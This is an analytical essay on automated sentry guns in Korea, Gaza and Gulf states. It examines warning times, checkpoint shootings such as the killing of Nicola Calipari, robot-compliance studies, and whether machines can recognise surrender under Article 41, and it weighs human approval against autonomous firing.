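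The same trial is also central to a dispute over whether the guns have been deployed in the DMZ. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that neither South Korean gun has ever been in service there, because the armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. But in July 2010 Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, reported that the army had installed a robot costing 400 million won (about $330,000) at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* repeats that report and quotes a defence ministry spokesman, who confirmed only that the military was testing such robots "along the border". Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) places the guard post on the southern side of the zone.

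The gun could have been there despite the armistice, since soldiers have kept machine guns on that front anyway. In May 2020 North Korean soldiers fired one, apparently by accident, and hit a South Korean position, according to StrategyPage (2020). Sources may also disagree partly because they use terms differently. One unit on trial is hardly a fielded system, and newspapers often use "DMZ" for the whole fortified border. The army most likely tried the gun in 2010 at a post inside the zone or on its edge. Its later history is less certain. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational, but by 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen listed the model as retired, after experimental use in Afghanistan and Iraq.

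In an earlier test, South Korea spent a year trying out sensors and armed robots from Samsung and its subcontractors, then halted its plans to replace human guards on parts of the border, according to *Humans 1, Technology 0* (Dunnigan, 2008). The sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops crossing the zone. If this account is right, the system failed at detection, the first step, and could neither warn nor shoot the intruders it missed. This is a reason to treat the claimed range of two miles with caution.

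### Sentry Tech on the Gaza border

Israel's army adopted Sentry Tech, which it calls See-Shoot, after withdrawing from Gaza in 2005. The gun sits in an armoured pillbox behind folding shields, and a fibre-optic cable connects it to an operations room. Defense Industry Daily describes a 12.7 mm machine gun that can cover ground 1 to 1.5 km deep. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives the calibre as 7.62 mm, so the army may have used both.

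Ground sensors and aircraft, as well as the cameras, feed targets to the system. Opall-Rome (2007), in *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*, wrote of "automated kill zones", but the automation was in the sensing. Schneier (2007), a writer on security, thought the weapon philosophically no different from a land mine. But according to the passage he was commenting on, somebody verifies and authorises each target before an operator presses a button, which is an important difference.

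NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes the early steps in responding to an intruder, as seen from a control room at Nahal Oz. Each soldier watched three screens with five views apiece and switched between colour, black-and-white and thermal pictures. When a Gazan came too close to the fence, a soldier marked the spot with a red diamond. A siren then alerted the soldiers in the room, but the person at the fence, a couple of miles away, did not hear it. The location went up the chain of command or out to troops in the field.

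According to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*, the operator picks out a suspicious person and, if an officer authorises it, aims and fires the gun with a joystick. Microphones on the tower let her hear the shot.

The operator's spoken challenge is harder to trace. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2007 report for it, and neither NPR nor The National describes anyone giving one. This does not prove that operators skipped the warning, but the claim that they give one is based on a description of the equipment. None of these accounts includes how often operators speak, in what language, or how long they wait.

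The National reported in 2010 that the Israeli army had admitted shooting dead at least two Palestinians with Sentry Tech in a single month, several hundred metres inside Gaza. Israeli media put the total killed at several dozen, and the army would not give a figure. At the time, the army enforced an unmarked closed strip up to 300 metres deep on the Gaza side. A senior Israeli official had said that people understood perfectly well that the area was off-limits. Perhaps most did, but an unmarked boundary is a poor way to warn people.

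The guns' dependence on the control room became a weakness when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Hamas drones reportedly dropped explosives into some of the turrets, according to the Middle East Institute. An army investigation found that a See-Shoot operator killed a double-digit number of attackers as they tried to storm one town. But the sector had only one working control station for its four remote-controlled machine guns, so the operator had to choose which gun to use, Ynet reported.

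Remote guns are still in use there. In June, Mohanna and Bigot (2026) reported in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* that Israel had mounted machine guns on surveillance cranes, and that residents were avoiding rooftops and open ground because of them. The word "automatic" in the headline does not establish that these guns choose their own targets, since every machine gun is automatic in that it keeps firing while someone holds the trigger. People who see a gun on a crane certainly have a warning, but they cannot tell from it which movements are safe.

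The rules for opening fire can be hard to establish, even for the soldiers who apply them. *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026) reports that, in the same month, field commanders said they had orders to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire near the "yellow line", the ceasefire line in Gaza, while the military said that nothing had changed. The dispute was about troops in general, but remote sentry-gun operators work under the same kind of orders. If those orders change, an operator may use the same gun to fire at someone who would not have been shot at a week earlier.

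### The Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, a South Korean company, finished the Super aEgis II in 2010. It carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, a colour camera, a thermal camera and a laser range finder, and supposedly detects a person three kilometres away in daylight. It can reportedly also sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. DoDAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by their uniforms, which would help with soldiers but not with civilians such as shepherds.

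The company designed the gun to carry out every step without an operator. It could use a speech interface to question and warn the people it detected, and then open fire. The published descriptions do not explain how the gun was to judge the answers.

Prospective buyers worried that DoDAAM's gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a choice of three control modes. In the strictest, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate manual command to shoot. The company is the only source for the claim that every customer chose this mode, and customers could presumably switch modes later. Still, the pressure for human approval came from prospective users who did not object to sentry guns as such. According to press reports, customers included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important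 sites.

StrategyPage reports that during the exchange of fire in May 2020, a Super aEgis II in a concrete tower on the Korean border did not fire when its operators ordered it to, and that nobody had explained why. It also says that the gun can fire automatically, but that operators in a control centre usually fire it. Both claims rest on this single source. They do not necessarily contradict Boulanin and Verbruggen, since South Korea could have installed the gun after they published their survey in 2017.

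### The case for a gun that does not wait

As far as anyone has shown, all three guns waited for human approval before firing. Velez-Green argues that in some places this is a mistake. He reasons that leaders tend to start wars when they expect to win, so a stronger defence makes war less likely, and waiting for approval weakens the defence. An operator in charge of several guns cannot keep up with waves of attackers or with break-ins at several points at once. A sniper can shoot and escape while the operator is still confirming the target. South Korea has 250 kilometres of border to defend, and its capital is only 35 miles behind it. He therefore thinks a gun that fires by itself under supervision would deter North Korea better than one that needs approval.

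Some evidence supports the point about overload. Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* cites a NATO study in which people's performance fell by half when they monitored two drones instead of one. The operator who had four guns and one control station on 7 October also had to leave guns idle during an assault. But the obvious remedy in that case was to have the other control stations working and staffed, a much less drastic change than removing the approval step.

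Velez-Green's own evidence weakens the deterrence argument. He argues that South Korea could never admit to an autonomous mode, but if it denies having one, the mode can deter only an enemy who doesn't believe the denial.

He accepts that the sensors cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so he would use such guns only where civilians cannot be present. He writes that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most refugees from North Korea travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. In his view, anyone who comes within range can therefore reasonably count as a combatant. He would not put the gun on the US-Mexico border, where very few of the people crossing are a military threat. He also wants operators to be able to switch the gun off, by a signal or by hand at the machine, but concedes that this would probably come too late for the first people it wrongly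 shot.

But people who are not attackers also cross the zone. In 2009 a South Korean wanted by the police crossed it to seek asylum in the North, according to StrategyPage (2010). Dunnigan listed refugees among the people the sensors missed in the earlier test. Someone who is lost could also wander in. A deserting soldier fits the profile because he belongs to the enemy's army, but he may be coming to surrender.

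Both such crossings and raids are rare. StrategyPage noted in 2010 that the last two North Korean incursions had happened four years earlier, and that both times the soldiers retreated when South Korean troops fired at them. The only crossing it mentions since then was the fugitive's. These are few incidents from one magazine, and some incursions may be missing because North Korean commandos would try to avoid detection. Even so, they suggest that in a quiet year a figure in the zone could easily be someone no South Korean officer would want to kill, whereas during an invasion nearly everyone in front of the guns would be an attacker.

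Velez-Green's argument therefore works best for a mode reserved for a mass assault. It is much weaker on an ordinary night, when there is less need to hurry and presuming that everyone is an enemy reverses the legal presumption of civilian status.

### How much time there is to warn

A simple formula gives the time for everything between detection and the last moment to act:

time available = (detection distance − distance at which the intruder can do harm) ÷ speed

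Suppose a gun's sensors pick up people at 800 metres and an intruder becomes dangerous at 100 metres. An intruder walking at 1.5 metres a second takes about 467 seconds, or nearly eight minutes, to cover the 700 metres between those points. A runner at 5 metres a second takes 140 seconds. A car doing 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) that comes round a bend and is first visible at 300 metres reaches the 100-metre mark in about 13 seconds.

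Which steps fit depends on how long each one takes. These durations are rough guesses for illustration: 5 seconds for an operator to look at the picture, 10 to speak a challenge twice, 20 to wait for a reaction, 30 for a second challenge with a searchlight and another wait, 30 to get an officer's approval, and 15 for a warning shot and a last pause. The whole sequence would take 110 seconds.

| Intruder | Time available | What fits |
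|---|---|---|
| Walker, detected at 800 m | 467 seconds | The full sequence, with almost six minutes left over to send a patrol |
| Runner, detected at 800 m | 140 seconds | The full sequence once, with 30 seconds to spare |
| Car, detected at 300 m | 13 seconds | A look at the picture and a light or siren; no spoken exchange and no call to an officer |

The car is the only case in which an army might plausibly say it had too little time to give a warning before firing, and even 13 seconds are enough for a warning that the driver can take in at a glance. If the operator looks at the picture for 5 seconds and then switches on a red light, a driver who reacts within a second and a half and brakes hard will stop about 4 seconds after the light comes on, having gone a little over 40 metres. That leaves 3 or 4 seconds to see whether the car is slowing down. If the light comes on automatically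 when the car appears, the operator also gets back most of the first 5 seconds. Automating the warning therefore saves time in the fastest case involving people, while leaving the decision to shoot with the operator.

The result depends on the distances assumed, and how close an intruder must come to do harm depends on what he is carrying. A man with a rifle may be dangerous at 300 metres. If so, the runner leaves 100 seconds, which is too short for the full sequence. A sniper who can hit a guard from 800 metres leaves no time at all, which makes Velez-Green's example of a gunman who shoots and disappears one of his better ones.

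Counting the time available for the warning from detection at 800 metres may be too generous. If people can make out a loudspeaker only from 300 metres, the walker has 133 seconds to hear and obey, and the runner has 40. The operator will have finished examining the image by then. A challenge and a wait take up 30 of the runner's 40 seconds. The remaining 10 are too few for an officer who first hears of the intruder at that point, but may be enough for one who has been watching since the alarm. Much of the delay in getting approval comes from taking these steps one after another, when an officer could be considering the case while the intruder is still walking or the warning is still playing.

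Lookouts on the Gaza ceasefire line complained about this kind of delay in August 2026. They said that Hamas fighters were approaching the line daily and that troops had to wait for authorisation to open fire (Israel National News, *Gaza lookouts warn of October 7 echoes as Hamas tests IDF response*, 2026). The lookouts consider the wait dangerous, but it may be the only chance to turn back for someone who has approached the line by mistake.

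Several intruders at once divide the operator's attention. One challenge can reach a whole group, but the operator has to look at each person separately and can aim only one gun at a time. If four runners come from four directions, the operator has to divide the 140 seconds among them, which leaves 35 for each. This is why Velez-Green worries about waves of attackers, and it is also a reason to have more operators.

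Before Israel left Gaza, Gabi Ashkenazi, then the outgoing deputy chief of its general staff, said the army would use cameras and networks to "transform depth, which we'll lack, into time". The zone along the fence that was closed to Palestinians had once been a kilometre wide, but ceasefire agreements over the following years reduced it to 100 metres, according to an army investigation described in Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*. That cut the time a runner would need to cross it from 200 seconds to 20. Operators could still see far into Gaza on camera, but the people they saw there included farmers on tractors, and they had much less reason to treat someone as an intruder until that person entered the closed zone.

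A wider zone leaves more time for a warning but restricts the people who own the land. Palestinians told NPR that the limits on approaching the fence cut them off from valuable farmland. On a road, the army can gain time with less disruption by making cars slow down. Without any new software for the gun, concrete blocks that force drivers to weave at 5 metres a second would stretch the 13 seconds to 40, long enough for an operator to look at the picture, speak a challenge and wait for an answer.

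## Whether a warning is received and understood

Forty seconds help a driver who is willing to turn back only if he hears or sees the warning, understands it, believes it, knows what to do and can do it in time. To believe it, he must expect the guards to shoot if he ignores it, and realise that the warning is meant for him and comes from guards, not from robbers or the enemy.

Suppose that each of these four conditions holds for 90% of the people who have got past the ones before it. The share of willing people who manage to comply is then:

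0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, about 34 of every 100 people willing to turn back will keep coming, and on a screen they look like people who have ignored an order. The 90% is only an illustration. For 95 of the 100 to turn back, each condition would have to hold 98.7% of the time. If only half of those who hear a loudspeaker understand its language, and the other conditions stay at 90%, about 36 turn back.

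Repeating a warning helps less when the first one failed for a lasting reason, such as deafness. If the second attempt had the same chance of success as the first, it would raise the number of people turned back from 66 to 88 out of 100. But if half of the 34 failures have lasting causes, a repeat turns back only about 11 of the other 17, for a total of 77. A guard who follows a shout with a light has a better chance, because the light can reach people who could not hear the shout.

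### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the night of 4 March 2005, an American soldier in Baghdad fired on a car taking the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena to the airport. Italian agents had recovered her from kidnappers about twenty minutes earlier. The shots wounded her and killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who had negotiated her release. US Army investigators reconstructed the encounter almost second by second, and an Italian blog republished their account as *Verbale Calipari* (2005).

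Seven soldiers with two vehicles were closing a ramp onto the airport highway. They had picked two landmarks as an Alert Line and a Warning Line. The plan was to have a spotlight and a green laser on a driver's windscreen by the time he reached the Alert Line, and to fire warning shots if he reached the Warning Line. The soldier in the turret held the spotlight in one hand and fired the warning burst with the other.

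| Distance from the gun | What happened | Time since the gunner saw the car |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | The gunner sees the car and shines the spotlight on it before it reaches the Alert Line | 0 s |
| 119 m (Alert Line) | A second soldier puts the laser on the windscreen; the gunner shouts | 0.9 s |
| 83 m (Warning Line) | The gunner fires two to four rounds into the grass, then swings the gun onto the car | 2.6 s |
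| 38 m | The car stops, with eleven bullet holes in it | Under 8 s |

The second and third times are calculated from the distances and the soldiers' estimate that the car was travelling at 50 miles an hour. The last is based on the investigators' finding that no more than seven seconds passed between the car crossing the Alert Line and stopping. The shooting lasted about four seconds.

The American and Italian governments disagreed about the car's speed. According to Arie, in *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, the driver and Sgrena said that the car had been doing about 43 miles an hour and had begun to slow well before the ramp. The difference matters less than the dispute suggests, because a car covers the 36 metres between the two lines in 1.6 seconds at 50 miles an hour and in 1.9 seconds at 43. At the higher speed, a driver who took a second and a half to react to the laser would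 barely have touched the brake before the first shots. Three weeks later, a radar operator measured ordinary traffic at the same spot, on a dry road, at averages of 44 and 46 miles an hour, so the speed that alarmed the soldiers was not far above normal.

The driver, another Italian agent, did not know that the ramp was closed. He was driving on a wet road with his window half open to listen for threats, and was on the phone telling a colleague that all was well. When the shooting started, he said "they are attacking us", and he braked only when bullets began to hit the car. He later said that the lights and the shots had come only seconds apart, and the Army's own measurements support this.

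The investigators concluded that the gunner had complied with his rules of engagement. The military announced that the death was not due to negligence, according to its news service, DVIDS, and disciplined nobody. If the investigators were right, the soldiers followed the procedure correctly and still killed a man who had no hostile intent. Human Rights Watch (2005) blamed poor preparation. The unit's written procedures gave no guidance on positions of this kind, there was no evidence that the soldiers had trained for them before reaching Iraq, and they had put out neither warning signs nor speed bumps. Arie reports that the signs were in storage. *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings* (2005), a statement from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), argues that such basic measures might have prevented the shooting. In October 2003, seventeen months before Calipari died,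 Human Rights Watch had urged the army to use lights and large Arabic signs at checkpoints.

The same soldiers had already turned back between 15 and 30 cars that evening, none of which got more than a few metres past the Alert Line. Their warnings worked on roughly 94 to 97% of drivers, compared with 66% in the example. The first failure still came within an hour and a half.

### Signs, voices, lights and shots

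Signs give people the most time because soldiers can put them well ahead of the danger. At 45 miles an hour, a sign 300 metres before the Alert Line would have given a driver 15 more seconds. A sign can also carry exact instructions, if the driver can see and read it. After the Calipari shooting, the Army's investigators recommended signs in Arabic and English with international symbols, and permanent notices on overpasses about possible checkpoints ahead.

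A spoken warning can be directed at one person and changed as that person moves, but distance and noise make it harder to hear. In open air, sound loses about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a loudspeaker that produces 120 decibels at one metre delivers about 70 at 300 metres, almost a second later. On a still night someone on foot would probably make out the words, although air also absorbs the high frequencies that distinguish many consonants. Someone in a closed car is much harder to reach. If the car's body blocks 25 decibels, the warning is about 45 decibels inside, while the engine and tyres produce perhaps 65. The Baghdad gunner's shout at a speeding car was hopeless, as the investigators acknowledged, and he shouted only because his training had made it a reflex.

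The listener also needs to know the language. After the shooting, the Italian driver and one of the American soldiers spoke in Spanish, the only language they shared, and the two governments later disagreed about what the driver had said. If the warning is given by radio, the listener must also be on the right channel and know that the call is for them. This became an issue when a US warship called Iran Air Flight 655 before shooting it down in 1988.

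Lights reach people instantly and need no translation, but they carry very little information. A driver with a spotlight in his eyes can't tell from it whether to stop, turn round or pull over, and can't see who is holding it. The Army's investigators found that the spotlight and laser had worked well at turning cars back, but that many drivers had screeched their tyres when stopping. They doubted that this was the best system from a civilian's point of view and recommended rotating lights and sirens instead. Drivers already know those signals from police cars and ambulances, so the change would help them understand and believe the warning as well as notice it.

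Warning shots are loud enough to hear through a car window, but they are the easiest signal to mistake for an attack. Bullets from a rifle or machine gun usually travel faster than sound, so a person near their path hears the crack of the bullet before the gun, which makes it hard to tell where the shots came from. On the Baghdad airport road, where Arie counts 135 insurgent attacks between November 2004 and March 2005, a driver had good reason to assume an ambush and speed up, which at a checkpoint looks like an attack.

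This may have happened to Calipari's driver. An American sergeant told investigators that the driver had described hearing shots from somewhere, panicking and accelerating. The Italians replied that the sergeant had misunderstood the driver's Spanish. The driver may also not have heard the warning burst as separate from the shots at the car, since both came within about four seconds. Either way, he did not take it as an instruction to stop. Warning shots are the signal people are most likely to misread, and a turret that can warn only by firing has no other signal to use.

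### Checkpoint records from Iraq

The US military logged thousands of similar encounters. In 2010 WikiLeaks released a database of nearly 400,000 military logs from 2004 to 2009, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2010), a British newsroom. The Bureau's staff went through the relevant entries by hand. Truthout reports that they found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or around convoys, in which 681 civilians and 120 insurgents died. At least 30 of the dead were children. Channel 4 (2010), the broadcaster that worked with the Bureau, adds that 2,218 civilians were wounded. Al Jazeera also reported 681 civilian deaths, according to 6abc's *Iraq WikiLeaks release offers new casualty details*, but its figure comes from the same logs and is not independent confirmation.

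Most of the incidents ended harmlessly, so the warnings often worked, or at least did no harm. But roughly one civilian was killed or wounded for every five incidents, and nearly six civilians were killed for each insurgent killed. Even where soldiers had good reason to expect car bombs, failure to respond to a warning was a poor sign of hostile intent.

Even when a warning usually works, most of the drivers who fail to stop can be harmless. Suppose 990 of 1,000 drivers would stop if they could, and the other 10 are attackers who will not. If the warning succeeds with 95% of the willing drivers, about 50 of them keep going along with the 10 attackers, so five out of six drivers who fail to stop are harmless. If it succeeds with only 66%, the harmless share is 97%. A challenge can help to identify people, but when attackers are rare, failure to answer is weak evidence of an attack until the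 guard has ruled out the ordinary reasons for it.

Some of those reasons appear in the logs. In one case quoted by Truthout, soldiers killed a local man in an old vehicle and afterwards noted that its brakes did not work, so he may have seen, understood and believed every signal but been unable to stop. In another, from Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*, relatives had to roll a man over to expose his abdomen, and he had no suicide vest.

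The ratio of civilians to insurgents may overstate how bad the warnings were. A bomber who reached a checkpoint and blew himself up may be logged as a bombing, and some attackers presumably turned back when a light hit them. Other errors understate it, because the side that fired also wrote the records. Islamweb reports that the army acknowledged 429 civilians killed or wounded in these incidents over one year, while the leaked logs for the period show 567. The logs also depend on what soldiers chose to write. ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, an index of files that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained, includes a case in which a patrol found an Iraqi man dead in his car from a bullet to the head. An officer's typed finding was that the soldiers had followed the rules, but a handwritten note on the same page reads "Proper escalation of force not used." Nobody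 had taken statements from Iraqi witnesses.

These records cover human soldiers, so the counts cannot predict how often an automated gun would fire. They are more useful for judging whether people would understand its warnings. A driver dazzled by a spotlight is in much the same position whether a soldier or a program switched it on, so an automated gun that used the same signals would cause most of the same misunderstandings.

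### Experiments with armed and security robots

People might still respond differently if they knew that a machine was challenging them. HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers* describes three years of work for the US Air Force in which James Bliss and colleagues tested this with simulated armed robots. Volunteers walked through a virtual market, buying items from 18 vendors. Along the way, a robot with a non-lethal weapon approached and demanded that they hand over a personal item. The researchers recorded whether people complied, how long they took to decide and how much they trusted the robot. The first year's 153 participants came from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, and some were living abroad. The later rounds used 140 people from the same countries except Israel.

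Americans and Chinese generally complied most often. Decision times are more relevant to a sentry gun. Most participants took longer to decide when the robot was on an offensive patrol rather than a defensive one, when it had lethal weapons as backup, and when it looked like a machine rather than a person. They also took longer when it carried pepper spray instead of a taser, even though they trusted it more, so hesitation did not simply reflect distrust. A sentry gun looks like a machine and carries a lethal weapon. If people hesitate for the same reasons, it needs to wait longer for an answer than a designer would guess from experience with human guards.

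The experiment provides little evidence of how much longer. The shoppers risked losing only an imaginary possession and faced no physical harm. Real fear might make people obey at once, freeze or run. The researchers also translated the robot's lines into each participant's language and checked the translations. This was good method, but it removed one of the most common reasons warnings fail, so the experiment mostly tested whether people believed the robot and were willing to obey. Participants said they had taken the task seriously, and the researchers have since begun a version with a virtual-reality headset.

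Unarmed robots can also get people to obey. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports laboratory experiments in which about half of the participants carried on with a tedious task on a robot's orders after saying they wanted to stop. But those participants only had to continue what they were already doing, whereas a warned intruder has to stop.

A second group of studies covers robots that guard doors. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a two-minute video of a robot checking badges. The robot admits two men and turns away a third, who looks confused and walks closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, then fires a strobe light into his eyes. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. The scene is a fair example of a warning that someone hears but does not understand.

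Viewers rated the robot's ability higher than its benevolence. On a seven-point scale, men gave it 4.30 for ability and 2.62 for benevolence, while women gave it 4.73 and 3.11. On a five-point scale of how much they would like to see such a robot in different places, a military installation scored 3.46, a college campus 2.57 and the home 2.00. The low benevolence ratings could matter at a fence, because people who doubt that a machine will spare them may see little point in stopping. But Gallimore and colleagues surveyed spectators who had read in advance what the robot was for and what it might do. They concede that people who faced the robot themselves might have answered differently, and that an ethics committee would be reluctant to approve such a test.

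Later work by Joseph Lyons and others has varied the robot more than the situation. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) varied the robot's reliability and the intentions it announced. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, varied how much authority it had to decide, with 340 participants. Both studies measured trust and willingness to see the robot in use, not obedience. The closest evidence suggests that giving reasons may do little to make a gun more convincing. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, explaining how a security robot had judged a threat made little difference to trust, though the study concerned people working alongside the robot, not people it challenged.

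Virtual reality may get closer to a real confrontation. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) treats the human and the robot as adversaries from the start, which few earlier experiments did. It also cites a field trial in which a police SWAT team used a robot with a camera and siren for five months and judged it suitable for hostage negotiation. This judgement came from the robot's users, but in a setting where the danger was real.

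### Whether a machine could wait longer

According to the Italian report that Arie summarises, the gunner in Baghdad felt threatened and was thinking about his young daughters as he counted the seconds. A machine has no such fear, so its owner can risk letting it hold fire for longer, as Schmitt and Thurnher suggested. Some of the people a frightened soldier would have shot will then turn out to be harmless.

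The Baghdad measurements suggest how much this could help. Suppose an unmanned turret had stood on the ramp with nobody near it, and had held its fire until the car was about to hit it. At 50 miles an hour, that would have added 3.7 seconds after the Warning Line. A driver who noticed the spotlight at 140 metres, took a second and a half to react and then braked firmly on the wet road would have stopped about 56 metres short of the gun, but well past the point where the soldier opened fire. Even an alert driver at that speed could at best have been slowing down when the soldier started shooting.

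However, this advantage depends on where people are, not on whether a person or software decides to fire. An operator in a control room two miles away is as safe as the software and can wait just as long. If the gun protects a barracks gate, a car bomb threatens the soldiers behind the gate, so neither the operator nor the software has the extra seconds to wait.

An automated gun also waits only as long as it is programmed to. A turret programmed with the Baghdad soldiers' two lines would have fired its warning burst at the same place, and would probably have hit the car sooner because it would not have had to put down a spotlight first. It could have measured the car's speed accurately, whereas the soldiers' estimates ranged from 50 to 80 miles an hour, according to the Italians. But an accurate reading of 50 would not have alerted the driver, who was on the phone. Extra time would have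 helped him only if the gun had used it to try a different signal from those he had already missed.

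## How a system recognises surrender or retreat and stands down

Extra time helps an intruder only if the gun or its operator can recognise his response. Someone who understands the challenge may raise his hands, drop what he is carrying, turn back, or lie down and stay still. On a thermal camera, some of these responses look much like the start of an attack.

### Whom the law protects

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article also protects anyone whom the attacker should have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, even if the attacker did not look.

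The law does not prescribe one way to surrender. Soldiers usually lay down their weapons and raise their hands, show a white flag, or call out. The ICRC notes, though, that France and Belgium treat the flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva centre for security governance, distinguishes attempting a surrender from processing and completing it. A gun can respond to the attempt by holding its fire, but soldiers have to go out to process and complete the surrender.

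An enemy soldier who retreats has not surrendered, and in wartime the other side may generally still shoot him, since he can return to fight. But a challenge at a fence is usually an order to go back, so someone who turns round is obeying it. If the guards shoot him anyway, other people will have little reason to obey the next warning. An army therefore has good reason to make its guns stand down when people retreat, even where the law does not require it.

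### What the sensors have to pick up

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests that a machine might find enemy soldiers by looking for human-sized heat sources within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Recognising surrender is harder because the machine also has to identify what the person is doing.

Recognising raised hands requires a detailed image. Suppose a thermal camera is 640 pixels wide and has a ten-degree field of view. At 800 metres it covers a strip about 140 metres wide, so each pixel spans about 22 centimetres. A raised arm is about three pixels long, and a hand is smaller than one pixel. Zooming in to two degrees reduces each pixel to about 4 centimetres, but the strip is only 28 metres wide, so the camera may miss a second intruder.

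If grass hides a dropped weapon, the software has to infer that the person is unarmed because it can no longer detect the weapon. But a weapon slung behind his back may also be out of view. The ICRC warns that sensor readings of a soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands could resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder the rifle and fire.

Turning back is the easiest response to detect because the system already tracks the person's distance from the fence. The software still needs a rule for someone who walks along the fence looking for the path home.

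A person lying still could be unconscious, obeying an order to get down, or aiming a rifle. Wounded people do not always lie still, either. The ICRC mentions soldiers who gesture incoherently because of pain, or who move towards the enemy's line to surrender and get medical care. A tracker would register soldiers moving towards the line as still advancing.

Velez-Green writes that the Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun recognises surrender motions, such as a person dropping a weapon and raising both hands. He gives no error rate, distance or test conditions. A gun that recognised raised hands at 50 metres in daylight might miss them at 500 metres in fog. The missing figures matter because a lost civilian without the access code would have to rely on this one feature if the gun ever fired by itself.

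### Sparrow's doubts about surrendering to a machine

Sparrow, who co-founded a group that campaigns for control of military robots, accepts that a machine could in principle recognise surrender, since people can. In 2015 he expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades, partly because computer vision was poor. It has improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of his case but not his argument about what gestures mean.

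The signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of military unit, so Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make it so plain that only a negligent or unreasonable enemy could miss it. This last intention matters because surrendering changes his legal status at once, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise.

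Some people only pretend to surrender. Using a false surrender to attack is perfidy, which the laws of war prohibit. If a machine always held fire when it detected raised hands, enemy soldiers could raise theirs whenever they were in danger and start fighting again after it had moved on. The machine could probably detect the deception if they opened fire immediately. But if the same unit raised its hands again, the machine would have to determine whether the earlier surrender had been false and whether this one was too.

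A fixed gun can handle a surrender more easily than a roaming robot can, because it stays in place and can keep a man with raised hands in view until guards arrive. It can fire if he reaches for a weapon. In case he is hiding a bomb, an operator can order him to stay where he is, well away from anyone he could hurt. A group is harder to handle if one man raises his hands while the others keep running.

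Sparrow describes three standards for how reliably a machine should recognise surrender. It could match soldiers as they actually perform in war, including the careless ones, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or come close to perfection, on the ground that people who have surrendered have a right never to be attacked. He does not choose between them, but thinks even the lowest would be hard to meet.

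He also considers ways round the problem, most of which fit a sentry gun badly:

- The weapon could fire only at people who are themselves shooting. This would avoid the problem, but the weapon could not stop an enemy who was only moving into position.
- Non-lethal weapons would reduce the number of deaths, but rubber bullets can kill, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be shot with those either.
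- Soldiers could carry radio beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships and tanks but "wildly implausible" for insurgents, and a shepherd would not have one.
- Armies could use autonomous weapons only where surrender is easy to see or hardly arises. A tank crew, for example, turns its turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. Sparrow thinks this is the most promising option, but it would rule out most weapons aimed at people on foot.

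Requiring human permission for every shot would also solve much of the problem. Sparrow objects that the weapon would then be useless when communications failed or the fighting was too fast for people to make good decisions. This is a serious drawback for a robot submarine, but a smaller one for a gun connected by cable to a control room.

If a weapon cannot recognise surrender reliably, Sparrow thinks its use may still be ethical on a "tight leash", when little time passes between launch and impact. For example, a torpedo crew may check that an enemy ship has not surrendered before firing. If the ship then surrenders while the torpedo is running, the result is a tragedy, but the crew has done nothing wrong. On a "long leash", the weapon may wait a long time and select its own targets, so nobody has checked whether the person it hits has surrendered. Sparrow is undecided about this case.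 He thinks it might be acceptable if the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough, but he suspects that attackers owe it to each person whose life is at stake to check.

By this test, the same sentry gun can be under close or loose human control. If an operator approves each shot, the bullet arrives within a couple of seconds of the check. If a commander switches the gun to automatic at dusk, hours may pass between that decision and a shot, and anyone who comes to the fence at three in the morning depends entirely on the software.

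### Replies to Sparrow

Wood (2025) replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that Article 41 protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so the soldier is responsible for making it clear and nobody has to read his mind. The recognised gestures also tend to leave him unable to fight, and Wood argues that machines can reliably detect patterns such as raised hands and a discarded weapon. He adds that some weapons already do so, but his evidence is a BBC article and Velez-Green's essay, both about South Korean guns.

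Wood's legal argument is persuasive, and a perimeter defence can make surrender easier to recognise than in open battle. The army can choose a posture that its software recognises well, such as kneeling with both arms out, and use an operator or a recording to tell the intruder to adopt it. Both sides then have an agreed sign, provided the intruder understands the order and is physically able to obey it.

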